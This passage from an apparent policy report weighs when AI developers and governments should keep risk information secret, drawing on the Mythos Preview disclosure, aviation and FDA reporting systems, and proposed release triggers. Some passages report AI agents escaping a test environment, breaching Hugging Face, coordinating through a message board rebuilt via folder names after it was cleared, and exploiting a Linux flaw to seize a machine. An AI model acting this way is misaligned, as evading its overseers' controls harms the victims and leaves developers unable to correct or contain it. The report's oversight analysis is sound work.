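3. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the important ones to a working group for that type of danger, led by an agency that knows the subject.
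4. The working group checks the finding and brings in the defenders who need to act, such as software companies or DNA suppliers.
5. The defenders prepare, sometimes with the help of the model itself.
6. The public learns of the capability only after defenders have had as much time as possible.

In one of their scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirms the finding. Federal agencies then use the model to find and patch flaws. A year later, an adversary builds a similar model but achieves very little with it.

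In the biological scenario, academics testing a design tool before its release discover the danger. Agencies and DNA suppliers develop better screening, and the government can ask the tool's developer to verify who its users are. They are forecast to have 6 to 12 months before many others can build a similar tool. It is uncertain whether they could finish in that time, and this is the hardest part of the proposal to test in advance.

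O'Brien and colleagues' process delays publication because it works only if malicious actors don't know that the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. Keeping the finding secret helps with the first condition, and securing the model helps with the second.

None of their seven recommendations sets a date for ending the secrecy. A slow agency can always use more time, so the aim of giving defenders as much time as possible sets no limit. Software makers face a deadline that someone else enforces, but here the government would both receive the warning and largely control when others heard it. A government that also hacks might keep some cyber capabilities secret for longer than its defenders need.

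The coordinator itself would be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues estimate it would handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year with 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million.

Congress has not created the system O'Brien and colleagues proposed. Their proposal built on Executive Order 14110, which required developers to give the Commerce Department certain test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The state AI laws cover some of the same information but mostly send it to state offices that can't organise a national defence, and the federal guidance of October 2026 doesn't cover capabilities found in ordinary tests. Quartz reports that Anthropic has promised designated government partners earlier access to some future models. That would give officials much of what O'Brien and colleagues wanted them to have, but only from one company that chose to provide it.

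### How Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic partly followed the 2024 proposal in its handling of Mythos Preview, but it did the coordinator's job itself and told the public much sooner. It announced the capability on April 7, 2026, withheld the model from general release and gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* reports that Anthropic had consulted CISA and privately briefed senior federal officials before the launch. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card, its report on a model's abilities and risks, without selling the model.

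| Date in 2026 | Recipients | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 7 | CISA and senior federal officials | Private briefings about the model |
| Several weeks before April 7 | Many of the first partners | Use of the model |
| April 7 | The public | News of the capability, a 244-page model card and details of some patched flaws |
| April 7 | 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations | Confirmed access for defensive work |
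| Mid-May | Partners | Permission to share findings outside the project |
| May 22 | The public | Totals of flaws found, checked, reported and fixed |
| June 2 | About 150 more organisations | Access, once they met security requirements |
| October 6 | Security professionals who qualify | Three levels of access, open to applications |

Anthropic kept most operational details secret. It said at the launch that more than 99 percent of the flaws had no patch yet, so describing them would have been irresponsible. For many of these flaws, it published only hashes, as it later did in its public ledger.

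The partners could not share freely at first. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, reports that they had asked for confidentiality before handing over sensitive findings, and that they worried about attackers targeting them. Anthropic wrote confidentiality protections into their agreements. In mid-May, about five weeks after the launch, it began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists or the public, as long as they followed the usual rules on unfixed flaws.

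The partners' worries were a good reason to keep their unfixed flaws, and perhaps their names, private, but a weak reason to keep general lessons inside the group, because companies outside it faced the same threat without having the model. The new terms are better, but they still let each partner decide whether to share anything useful it learns.

Outsiders could check the capability fairly well. In its May update, also called *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. While testing the model, Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. Mozilla fixed all 271, which suggests that the flaws were real.

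The number of serious flaws was harder to verify. By May 22, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source software as serious. Outside security firms and Anthropic had carefully checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,587 as real (90.6 percent), but only 1,094 as serious (62.4 percent). The public knows even less about the more than ten thousand serious flaws the partners had found in their own software, because Anthropic published only the total and a few examples.

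In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck in September, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws. Among the flaws listed with ratings from both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent as serious. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixed flaws, but the ledger listed 202.

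Garrity also found 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries, more than the number of fixes, and questioned Anthropic's claim that over 91 percent of checked findings were real. This comparison is less convincing because Anthropic had sent many findings unchecked, at maintainers' request, and these may account for most of the withdrawals. Garrity could find these problems only because Anthropic had published a separate record for each flaw.

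The episode also tested whether advance notice gives defenders enough time. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Most of the 90-day period remained, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. Early warning helps defenders much less if they lack the staff to act, and O'Brien and colleagues more or less assume in their cyber scenario that defenders have the staff.

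### Who gets access first

In the Mythos case, defenders needed the model as well as the warning, and Anthropic decided who received it. Four Comcast employees object to this arrangement in a paper published by Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank. They propose "Responsible Advanced Access", in which public rules would determine who gets early use of models with advanced cyber capabilities. This would distribute the capability itself, rather than information about it as in O'Brien and colleagues' process.

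The rules would have to specify who is eligible, what participants must do in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process, and who sets and enforces the terms. Technical details would stay private. The Comcast paper compares this with coordinated disclosure, where everyone can read a finder's policy without seeing the flaws it covers.

They argue that no developer knows all the software that critical infrastructure runs on, so a private selection will leave gaps. Glasswing's first group had such gaps, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged when the company added partners in June: power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented. Organisations in those industries that were left out at first waited eight weeks longer than the launch partners.

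They also argue that early access can distort competition. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the 11 named partners. Anthropic's announcement didn't identify the other 40 or so organisations, so a rival bank's customers couldn't tell whether their bank also had early access. Comcast has an interest in the proposed rules because it would probably qualify under them as a communications company, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

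The proposal is weaker on who would run the system. It names several existing government and industry bodies that could bring people together but doesn't choose one. Public rules would also take time to agree on, and if Anthropic had waited for them in April, its first partners would have started later. A developer could avoid that delay by publishing its own criteria at launch and letting a public body revise them afterwards. Anthropic has moved partway toward this by accepting applications for its three levels of access, though it still decides on them.

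### Whether an announcement helps rivals and attackers

Anthropic announced publicly in April that a model could find serious flaws in every major operating system and browser. That gave competitors a reason to train for the same ability and thieves a reason to try to steal the weights. O'Brien and colleagues' first condition, that malicious actors don't know about the capability, no longer held. From then on, defenders' extra time depended on keeping attackers from getting such models.

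Anthropic replies that other companies would soon have built similar models anyway. In June, it predicted that many AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. Anthropic benefits from people believing that its model is powerful and urgent to prepare for, so its forecast deserves some caution. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only three months after the announcement, and OpenAI had probably begun training the models behind them before April, so at least one competitor was already close. The announcement may still have made others hurry.

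Secrecy would have been hard to maintain in any case. More than 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, and each had to tell at least some of its staff what the model could do.

The strength of Anthropic's answer depends on how far behind competitors are. Suppose they would need nine months to match a capability if nobody announced it, and seven if somebody did. With an announcement, the defenders who already know about the capability would lose two months, but everyone else would have seven months to prepare instead of none. Now suppose competitors are six years behind and an announcement would cut that to three. The informed defenders would lose three years, which is too much if they could have removed most of the danger by themselves.

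The number of people who have to act also matters. Almost every organisation runs software that needs patching, and no developer could warn them all privately, so a public announcement about a cyber capability reaches many defenders who would otherwise not hear of it. DNA suppliers are few enough for an agency to contact directly, and the general public can do very little about their screening. A public announcement about a biological capability would therefore reach fewer additional defenders, while attackers would learn just as much from it.

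## What does secrecy gain, and what does it cost?

Besides keeping dangerous details from attackers, secrecy may make companies more honest. A developer that expects outsiders to read its account of a failure has good reason to keep it short and vague. Hoefer warns that plaintiffs and prosecutors could use such an account against the developer. Competitors could use it too. Medical device sales representatives, for example, can print out public reports of a rival product's failures to win over doctors, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*.

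This argument is plausible but makes two assumptions. The first is that outsiders couldn't get the information another way. Someone who sues a developer can usually demand its internal records, so confidentiality mainly protects the company from people who don't yet know they have a reason to sue. The second is that the company fears outsiders more than it fears the agency receiving the report. If that agency can fine the company, a promise not to publish may not make the company any franker.

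### Secrecy and immunity

Secrecy limits who can read a report, and immunity limits what those readers can do with it. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard draws on years as director of NASA's confidential aviation reporting system to distinguish two kinds of immunity.

Suppose a developer reports that its staff switched off a monitoring tool by mistake. Confidentiality keeps the report from the public, but the regulator could still use it to fine the developer. Under "use immunity", the regulator may not use the report as evidence, but could still fine the developer if it learned of the mistake another way. Under "transactional immunity", the regulator may not fine the developer for the mistake at all.

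A government can grant secrecy and immunity separately. The state AI laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but the exemption doesn't stop officials from acting on them, and in Illinois the attorney general is one of the recipients. NASA's system, by contrast, protects the people who report and publishes much of what they write.

### What pilots tell NASA

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and flew into a mountaintop near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

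The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began collecting reports of such incidents in 1975. It promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them and waived many penalties, but pilots and controllers distrusted an agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no enforcement power over them, to run the system. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

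The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Filing a report is voluntary and open to anyone. NASA deletes everything that could identify the people involved. It date-stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name, returns it as proof of filing, and keeps no copy.

The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of the same violation from another source, it can record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

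- the violation was accidental;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person reported to NASA within 10 days.

Reports about crimes and accidents get no protection. NASA sends them to the responsible investigators with the names still attached.

NASA puts selected reports in a public database, prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter and alerts organisations that can remove a hazard. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. Billings, a NASA researcher, gives some early evidence that the alerts were useful. In the reporting system's first quarter, NASA sent 130 alerts and received responses to 108, and in 70 of those cases someone was taking action.

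It is harder to establish whether people report because of these protections. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an FAA scheme for reporting near-collisions that ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and the scheme collapsed. When NASA took over the later programme in 1976, reports rose about tenfold. Both claims come from witnesses at a 1979 congressional hearing who wanted to keep immunity, so they deserve some caution.

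The collapse of the first scheme suggests that immunity matters. The increase in 1976 is better evidence that a trusted recipient matters than that immunity does, because the FAA's own programme had already offered to waive penalties. But pilots' and controllers' associations also began recommending the system that year, which probably explains part of the increase.

In 1979, FAA head Langhorne Bond tried to abolish the waiver of penalties while keeping reporters anonymous. He said the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. He also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule.

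After almost everyone in aviation protested, the FAA kept the waiver but narrowed it. The waiver had covered everyone involved in a reported incident, but from July 1979 it covered only the person who filed the report, and only if that person had a clean record.

People kept reporting after the waiver was narrowed. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives an average of about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 in 2023. Online forms have since made reporting easier, so these figures don't prove that the narrower waiver had no effect, but they do show that a reporting system can grow for decades without blanket immunity. Reynard thought a system might succeed even if it waived no penalties, but considered it essential to ban using the reports against people.

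This evidence applies only partly to AI companies. Waiving a penalty addresses pilots' worries about their licences, but not a developer's additional worries about lawsuits, customers and its share price. Frontier developers would also be harder to keep anonymous than the pilots who report to NASA, because there are only a handful of developers and thousands of pilots. The Hugging Face break-in was also closer to an accident than a near miss, so aviation's rules would not have protected a report of it.

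The aviation system is a better model for reports from a developer's employees, because an engineer at a company with thousands of staff can often stay anonymous even when the company can't. It is weak evidence for keeping whole incident reports secret, since NASA withholds the names but publishes many of the accounts.

### What the FDA kept from surgeons

Medical device manufacturers must report suspected device-related deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The reports normally appear in a public database called MAUDE. In 1997, the FDA began letting some manufacturers report well-known problems in periodic spreadsheets, which it did not publish. Former FDA official Larry Kessler told KFF Health News that about 15 people had been reviewing thousands of reports a month, many so similar that the work was "mind-numbing". Shuren, who ran the agency's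 device centre, wrote in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the FDA granted 108 of these exemptions in all. He said the summaries let reviewers concentrate on new and poorly understood dangers.

The exemptions made the public database misleading. In 2016 it received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue. The unpublished spreadsheets contained nearly 10,000 stapler malfunctions, so the database showed less than 1 percent of the total. Surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the database after a stapler locked up during an operation and found nothing. Yet more than two thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Robert Califf, who led the FDA until 2017, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the exemption programme.

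The FDA ended the programme in June 2019, three months after KFF Health News published its investigation, and released the old data. FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting Data Files* puts the total number of events in the data at more than 6 million. The release roughly doubled the number of publicly available incident reports, according to ICIJ's *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports*. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* found that breast implants accounted for nearly half a million of them.

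The FDA began a review of stapler safety soon after the 2019 investigation and later moved the devices into a stricter category. But it had received more than 5,100 reports about staplers in the first 28 months of the exemption, and one of its officials wrote about them in a medical journal in 2004. Although publicity may not have been the only cause of the review, the timing suggests that a regulator can have a warning for well over a decade and tighten the rules only after outsiders learn of it.

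Secrecy also made it harder to compare manufacturers fairly. Medtronic, described as the market leader in staplers, used the exemption until July 2017, while its main competitor, Ethicon, said it had not. A hospital comparing the two companies' public records would have seen Ethicon's reports in full but not Medtronic's.

Manufacturers had to report either way, and the FDA introduced the summaries to save work, so the programme wasn't a direct test of candour. But if publication discouraged reporting, we might expect fewer reports after 2019. FDA's *MDR Data Files* lists about 1.05 million device records in the public database for 2018 and 2.89 million for 2025. The end of the exemptions explains only part of that increase, because manufacturers had sent about 481,000 summary reports in 2017. Doctors may also be using more devices, and the totals don't measure how frank each report is. Still,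 publication didn't stop manufacturers from reporting when the law required them to.

Quarterly tables of AI near misses would save officials' time, as the FDA's spreadsheets did, but not every table needs to be secret. In 2017 the FDA began requiring manufacturers to publish at least the number of events in each summary, and that rule would be easy to copy. The comparison is weaker for technical details, because a report on an AI near miss may describe an unfixed software flaw that attackers could use, while a list of stapler malfunctions doesn't help anyone attack a patient.

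| | Aviation (ASRS) | Medical device summaries, 1997–2019 | California's AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals, voluntarily | Manufacturers, by law | Frontier developers, by law |
| Recipient | NASA, which can't punish them | The FDA, which regulates them | Office of Emergency Services |
| Protection for the reporter | Anonymity, a ban on using the report, and often no penalty | No public report on each event | Exemption from public-records law |
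| What the public can read | Selected reports without names | The number of events, from 2017 | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |

### Unpublished tests of new models

Governments also keep their own work on AI risks secret. According to Semafor, the White House has asked frontier developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. It discussed a framework for evaluating cybersecurity risks with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details.

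AI safety advocates have criticised the secrecy. Regulators don't approve medicines by secret methods or put cars through secret safety tests, and people have little reason to trust an assessment if they don't know what it covers.

Semafor reports no official reason for the secrecy, but its columnist partly defends it. The columnist argues that the science of testing models is so immature that there isn't much to hide yet, and that nobody expects the government to certify a model as safe. The tests mainly give officials advance notice of what is coming. Some of what officials learn could help with cyberattacks and cyberdefence, and a government would want to keep that information private anyway.

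That is a good reason to withhold some results. The government should also keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But it could still publish which dangers it tests for, what result would lead it to object to a release, and whether it has ever objected. If the methods are immature, outside experts could help improve them. Publishing the framework would also keep people from assuming a model is safe just because the government has tested it.

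The secrecy is also uneven, because the companies that discussed the framework know more about it than anyone else. A smaller developer that wants to prepare for the tests may have to guess what they involve.

### Warning the largest banks first

On April 7, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo about Claude Mythos Preview. The head of JPMorgan Chase couldn't attend, though that bank was already a partner in Project Glasswing. The meeting produced no written record and no public statement, according to an essay by Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, on Notice & Comment, a Yale blog about regulation.

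Shah argues that the lack of a record could cause legal trouble for the banks. If attackers later broke into one of them, its shareholders could accuse the board of ignoring a warning. Investors could claim that the bank's public filings had left out a known risk, and the Federal Trade Commission could call its security unreasonable given the warning. The bank would have no official document to show what Bessent and Powell had told its chief executive.

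Shah wants the financial regulators and CISA to issue joint guidance for such meetings. It would have four parts:

1. Agencies would state in advance what justifies a meeting, such as credible evidence that a model finds or exploits software flaws much better than earlier tools.
2. They would specify who must attend, including the heads of the most important banks and of major energy and healthcare organisations.
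3. They would send a written summary to those who attended.
4. Each organisation would give the summary to its board's risk committee and document its response.

Officials may prefer not to keep a record, because a court can order them to produce it and it may limit what they can do later. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers are already writing their own versions, which the agencies can't correct. This is a convincing reason to keep a record, but the proposal mainly helps the organisations that attended the meeting. The summary would stay confidential, so a small bank would learn nothing from it and the public couldn't judge whether the warning was adequate. The agencies could at least announce that a meeting took place and who attended, which would reveal nothing about any bank's weaknesses.

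The briefing probably gave the five banks only a small advantage, because Anthropic announced the model's abilities on the same day. The other banks missed only whatever Bessent and Powell added. JPMorgan Chase had a much larger advantage because it could use the model to search for flaws in its own systems.

A longer head start would be harder to defend. Officials can reasonably begin with the largest banks because the failure of one would hurt many people. But if attackers find those banks well protected, they may turn to smaller ones that nobody has warned. A bank that learned weeks early about serious flaws in widely used software could also sell its shares in the companies that make the software. Regulation FD wouldn't prevent that, because it restricts what listed companies tell investors, not what officials tell banks. Selective warnings are fairest when the recipients have something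 urgent to fix, everyone else hears soon afterwards, and officials choose the recipients by published criteria.

### What can go wrong when only the regulator knows

A regulator may be unable to act on a report. Arnold and Llerena note that if reports stay in a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets few of the benefits. NASA can't correct aviation hazards either, but it can alert the people who can and publish the lesson for everyone else. State emergency offices have far less freedom to publish, and some state laws also restrict which other agencies may see developers' summaries of internal use.

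A regulator that relies on a company's report also knows only what the company chose to include. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack left open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions had put strong pressure on the agents, and whether anything similar had happened before. California's form includes none of these questions, although the last one turned out to be important, given the earlier alerts at OpenAI.

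If everything stays private, the public can't judge the company or the regulator. GovAI notes that although several places already had reporting laws, people learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, government evaluators, and the companies that rogue agents had breached.

Secrecy also keeps information from other people who could use it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident reports, including finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. Insurers and rival developers can't use reports in these ways if they never see them. Arnold and Llerena write that some of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack came from academics, online sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors, who could ask them only because the companies had published something.

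### Safe harbours, investigators and whistleblowers

GovAI and Kolt et al. both favour safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports a problem. Kolt et al. would also penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting.

The aviation rules are a good starting point because they protect the report much more than the conduct it describes. A similar rule for AI could stop a regulator from using a prompt, honest report as evidence for a fine, but still let it act on evidence from other sources. Like aviation's rule, it should exclude crimes and serious harm. It should also let victims sue, because a safe harbour that stopped Hugging Face from recovering its costs would make the victim pay for OpenAI's honest reporting.

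Requiring a clean record would work badly for AI developers. A careful pilot can easily go five years without breaking a rule, but a developer that runs millions of tests would probably lose its protection within months. A better condition would be that the developer has fixed the faults it reported earlier. That would also give developers less reason to report everything just in case, as the airline with the blank forms did.

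Independent investigators depend less on candour if they can demand records. The official investigation of the TWA crash uncovered the other airline's near miss six weeks earlier. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. A company would also have less reason to write a misleading report if it expected investigators to check it. For serious incidents, independent investigation seems the most valuable of the remedies, though it needs scarce experts and may take months.

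Auditors can check more routinely whether a company reports what it finds. But the company usually chooses and pays them, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the next contract. Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators approve the auditors, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Legislators can examine the regulator as well as the company. When Bond complained in 1979 that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions, Representative John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, looked into the figure. About 28 percent of the actions had failed because the FAA had not checked with NASA within the required 45 days. In another 40 percent, Burton found problems with the FAA's own equipment or procedures. A state legislature could similarly ask how many AI incident reports an office had received and what it had done about them. The answers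 wouldn't need to include any attack code, which limits the damage if somebody leaks them.

None of these checks helps much if a company hides an incident and nobody outside suspects it. Employees may be the only people who can reveal it, which is why Bommasani and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers. They also recommend safe harbours for outside evaluators, who may find problems the company missed. California and Illinois already protect certain employees, but an employee has little reason to risk reporting if officials can't act.

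A body modelled on NASA's system could give employees a safer way to report near misses. It would have no power to punish anyone, and it would remove names from reports and publish what it learned. Its main difficulty would be hiding who wrote a report. If only six people at a company knew about an event, managers could work out who reported it even without a name. To prevent this, the body might have to wait for similar reports from other companies and publish them together.

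## Which information should be withheld, for how long, and what should trigger its release?

Proposed rules for AI risk information mostly cover what developers should report and to whom. They include much less about when secrecy should end, although securities law and computer security both rely heavily on end dates.

### Four proposals and the people behind them

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities to governments, other developers and independent experts. They discuss when developers should report but don't settle it. A developer could report a fixed number of days before or after releasing a model, or when the model crosses a capability threshold, though that threshold is harder to define. Governments could receive reports at the same time as other developers, or earlier.

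They are more specific about how to divide up a report, proposing that the version for competitors would describe what the model did but leave out its architecture, training methods and data. Other developers and experts might receive reports without the company's name, but governments would know who had sent them. If the scheme were voluntary, companies could pay a deposit when they joined and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith.

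Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, where two of the co-authors also worked. That may be one reason the framework protects commercial information so carefully, though it would also give governments much more detail about training than the American state laws do.

Governments and companies have since adopted parts of Kolt and colleagues' proposal. Developers must report some incidents, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties for misreporting close to those Kolt and colleagues wanted. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to report an incident and making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But independent experts still have no right to see the reports.

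Sharing between developers has gone further. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that the forum's members signed in March 2025. Under it, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", and may use what they receive only for safety and security. The forum reports "concrete" improvements in the first year but gives no figures.

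The forum wants governments to keep this kind of sharing separate from compulsory incident reports. Near misses would generally go through voluntary channels, and telling other members about a problem would not create a legal duty to report it. Reporting deadlines would leave time for thorough analysis. The forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow, but their worry that rushed reports will be wrong is reasonable.

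The forum published this brief on May 12, 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of the company's agents got stuck that same day on a training task that needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes, and the message board grew as a result. The forum thinks companies should voluntarily share this kind of early warning. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the activity by May 26, but OpenAI's report doesn't mention telling the other members. A voluntary channel works only if the company recognises that an event matters. A legal duty has the same weakness, but it would at least make someone at the company responsible for deciding whether an event matters.

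Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on unreleased models they use internally, with a general summary for the public and a more detailed confidential report for auditors and regulators. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of these models changed significantly. The authors come from MATS Research, a programme for AI safety researchers, and have no obvious commercial stake, though researchers like them would be among the main users of the reports. The proposal's weakness is that developers would decide what goes into each version until the risks of disclosure are better understood.

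Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require large developers to publish their safety plans and a summary of the tests on each new model. They could redact trade secrets, "confidential business information" and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the model's security, but would have to identify and briefly justify each omission. The framework doesn't require incident reports. Anthropic already published documents of this kind, so the rule would have required little change from it and put pressure on competitors that published less.

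California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, but it doesn't list confidential business information as a separate ground for them. That is an improvement, because the phrase could cover almost anything a company would rather not publish.

The four proposals disagree most clearly about near misses. Kolt and colleagues want these reported to governments, while the forum would mostly leave them to voluntary sharing. The proposals also give the public very different roles. Anthropic's framework mainly covers what the public can read, and the forum's brief sets no date for publishing anything.

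### Default periods for seven kinds of information

The table combines these proposals with existing laws and computer security practice. The last column lists the entries that come from a proposal, a law or an existing policy. The other entries, including most of the periods, are inferences from the comparison.

| Information | First recipient | Public at once | Default period of secrecy | Release trigger | Entries with a source |
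|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-enabling detail | Whoever can fix the flaw; for weapons, the agency responsible for that danger | That a problem exists, unless this guides attackers to it | Software: at most 90 days. Weapons: indefinite, with reviews | Software: a tested fix that users can install, or the deadline. Weapons: none | Specialist agencies: Kolt and colleagues. 90 days: Project Zero |
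| Unfixed safeguard weakness | Every developer whose model has it | The number of open reports | 30 days | The last affected developer's fix, or the deadline | Sharing among developers: Frontier Model Forum |
| Crossed capability threshold | The agency responsible for that danger | Usually which threshold, and what the developer is doing about it | Cyber: none. Biology: up to 90 days | Defenders are ready, the model's release, or the deadline | Government as a recipient: Kolt and colleagues |
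| Incident with an outside victim | The victim and the regulator, within 72 hours | What happened, when, and how people can protect themselves | 60 days for the full account | Repair of the victim's systems, or the deadline | Short notice, then a full report: Arnold and Llerena. 72 hours: New York and Illinois. 60 days: EU Code, for a final report |
| Near miss | The regulator and other developers | Nothing, unless others are in danger | Until the next quarterly summary | The date of the summary | Recipients: Kolt and colleagues |
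| Use of an unreleased model | An auditor and the regulator | A general summary of its uses and safeguards | At most 90 days | The model's release, or the deadline | Recipients, summary and a "short delay": Charnock and colleagues |
| Changed safety plan | The public | The new text, the reasons and marked redactions | None | The decision to change the plan | Publication with reasons: California. Marked redactions: Anthropic |

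Anything researchers publish about a security flaw is now available to AI agents as well as to human attackers. On July 19, OpenAI's agents downloaded a public exploit for a recently disclosed Linux flaw, adapted it to the machine they were running on and took full control of that machine. This doesn't prove that the exploit should have stayed secret, because the same agents had found several unknown flaws without help and OpenAI could have installed a fix if one was available.

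Almost every organisation has to prepare for a new cyber capability, so under the table's rules a developer can't keep the general finding secret. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made roughly this kind of disclosure in August, when it announced that its unreleased Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks and that it had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls. The announcement didn't explain how to carry out an attack. For a biological capability, withholding the finding for 90 days would give DNA suppliers time to start improving their screening. Defenders had 6 to 12 months in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario, so the developer might well need to ask for an extension.

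A risk threshold is a useful trigger for disclosure only if outsiders can tell when a model has crossed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety plans against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. If a threshold is vague enough, the company may never have to announce that a model has crossed it.

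They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without listing the changes or giving a clear reason, which makes it hard to tell a sensible revision from a retreat. California requires a justification, but gives a developer 30 days to publish a materially changed plan. A developer could apparently weaken its plan on Monday, release a model under it on Tuesday and publish the new plan four weeks later. There is little reason for this delay, since the developer already has the new text. It could publish the old and new versions side by side before the change takes effect.

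It is hard to decide when a report on an unreleased model is due. Charnock and colleagues doubt that there is a natural moment, since developers keep changing these models. They discuss a proposal for developers to update the report whenever a change undermines their previous argument that their use of the models is safe, with longer reports for larger changes. But some models do have a natural moment, such as Mythos Preview. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test its alignment before deploying it widely inside the company, and could have notified a regulator at the same time.

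Someone also has to check these reports. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. That seems optimistic, since the record can hurt the company only if someone later learns what really happened. They recognise that outsiders can't verify a report without access, and they find it promising that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of these risks.

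### How release triggers fail

A fix is a reason to publish because the danger has passed, and a leak or an attack in progress is a reason because secrecy has already failed. What is published after a fix should mainly explain what went wrong, while what is published during an attack should tell readers how to protect themselves.

A fix should trigger release only after someone outside the team that made it has tried to get around it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) describes how OpenAI patched a flaw in its package software, Artifactory, by July 6, cleared the agents' message board and believed it had solved the problem. Two days later, agents rebuilt the board by a different method, putting their messages in folder names. If OpenAI had published its account on July 6, it would have said the problem was solved when it was about to get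 much worse. A company could also delay release indefinitely by never declaring the fix complete, so the trigger also needs a deadline.

Deadlines are harder to dispute, but they apply whether or not publication is safe by then. The company also largely controls the date from which a deadline is counted, and it can meet a reporting deadline with a nearly empty report.

After a leak, it would be better to release only what people need to protect themselves, along with corrections to anything false, than to end all confidentiality. Ending it would let one employee or competitor force a company to publish an entire file by leaking a page of it. A company could also leak a flattering page itself. The company shouldn't be able to refuse to comment on a fact that is already widely known, as long as repeating it adds no danger.

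Independent discovery is a sensible trigger for release in principle, because information that two people have found separately probably won't stay secret for long. But it is hard to detect, since the finders usually don't know about each other and an attacker who finds a flaw won't report it. A central office could notice when two reports match. California and New York both let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but officials are required to review only the developers' reports and may choose whether to review the public's. An outsider's report that matched a company's could therefore go unread.

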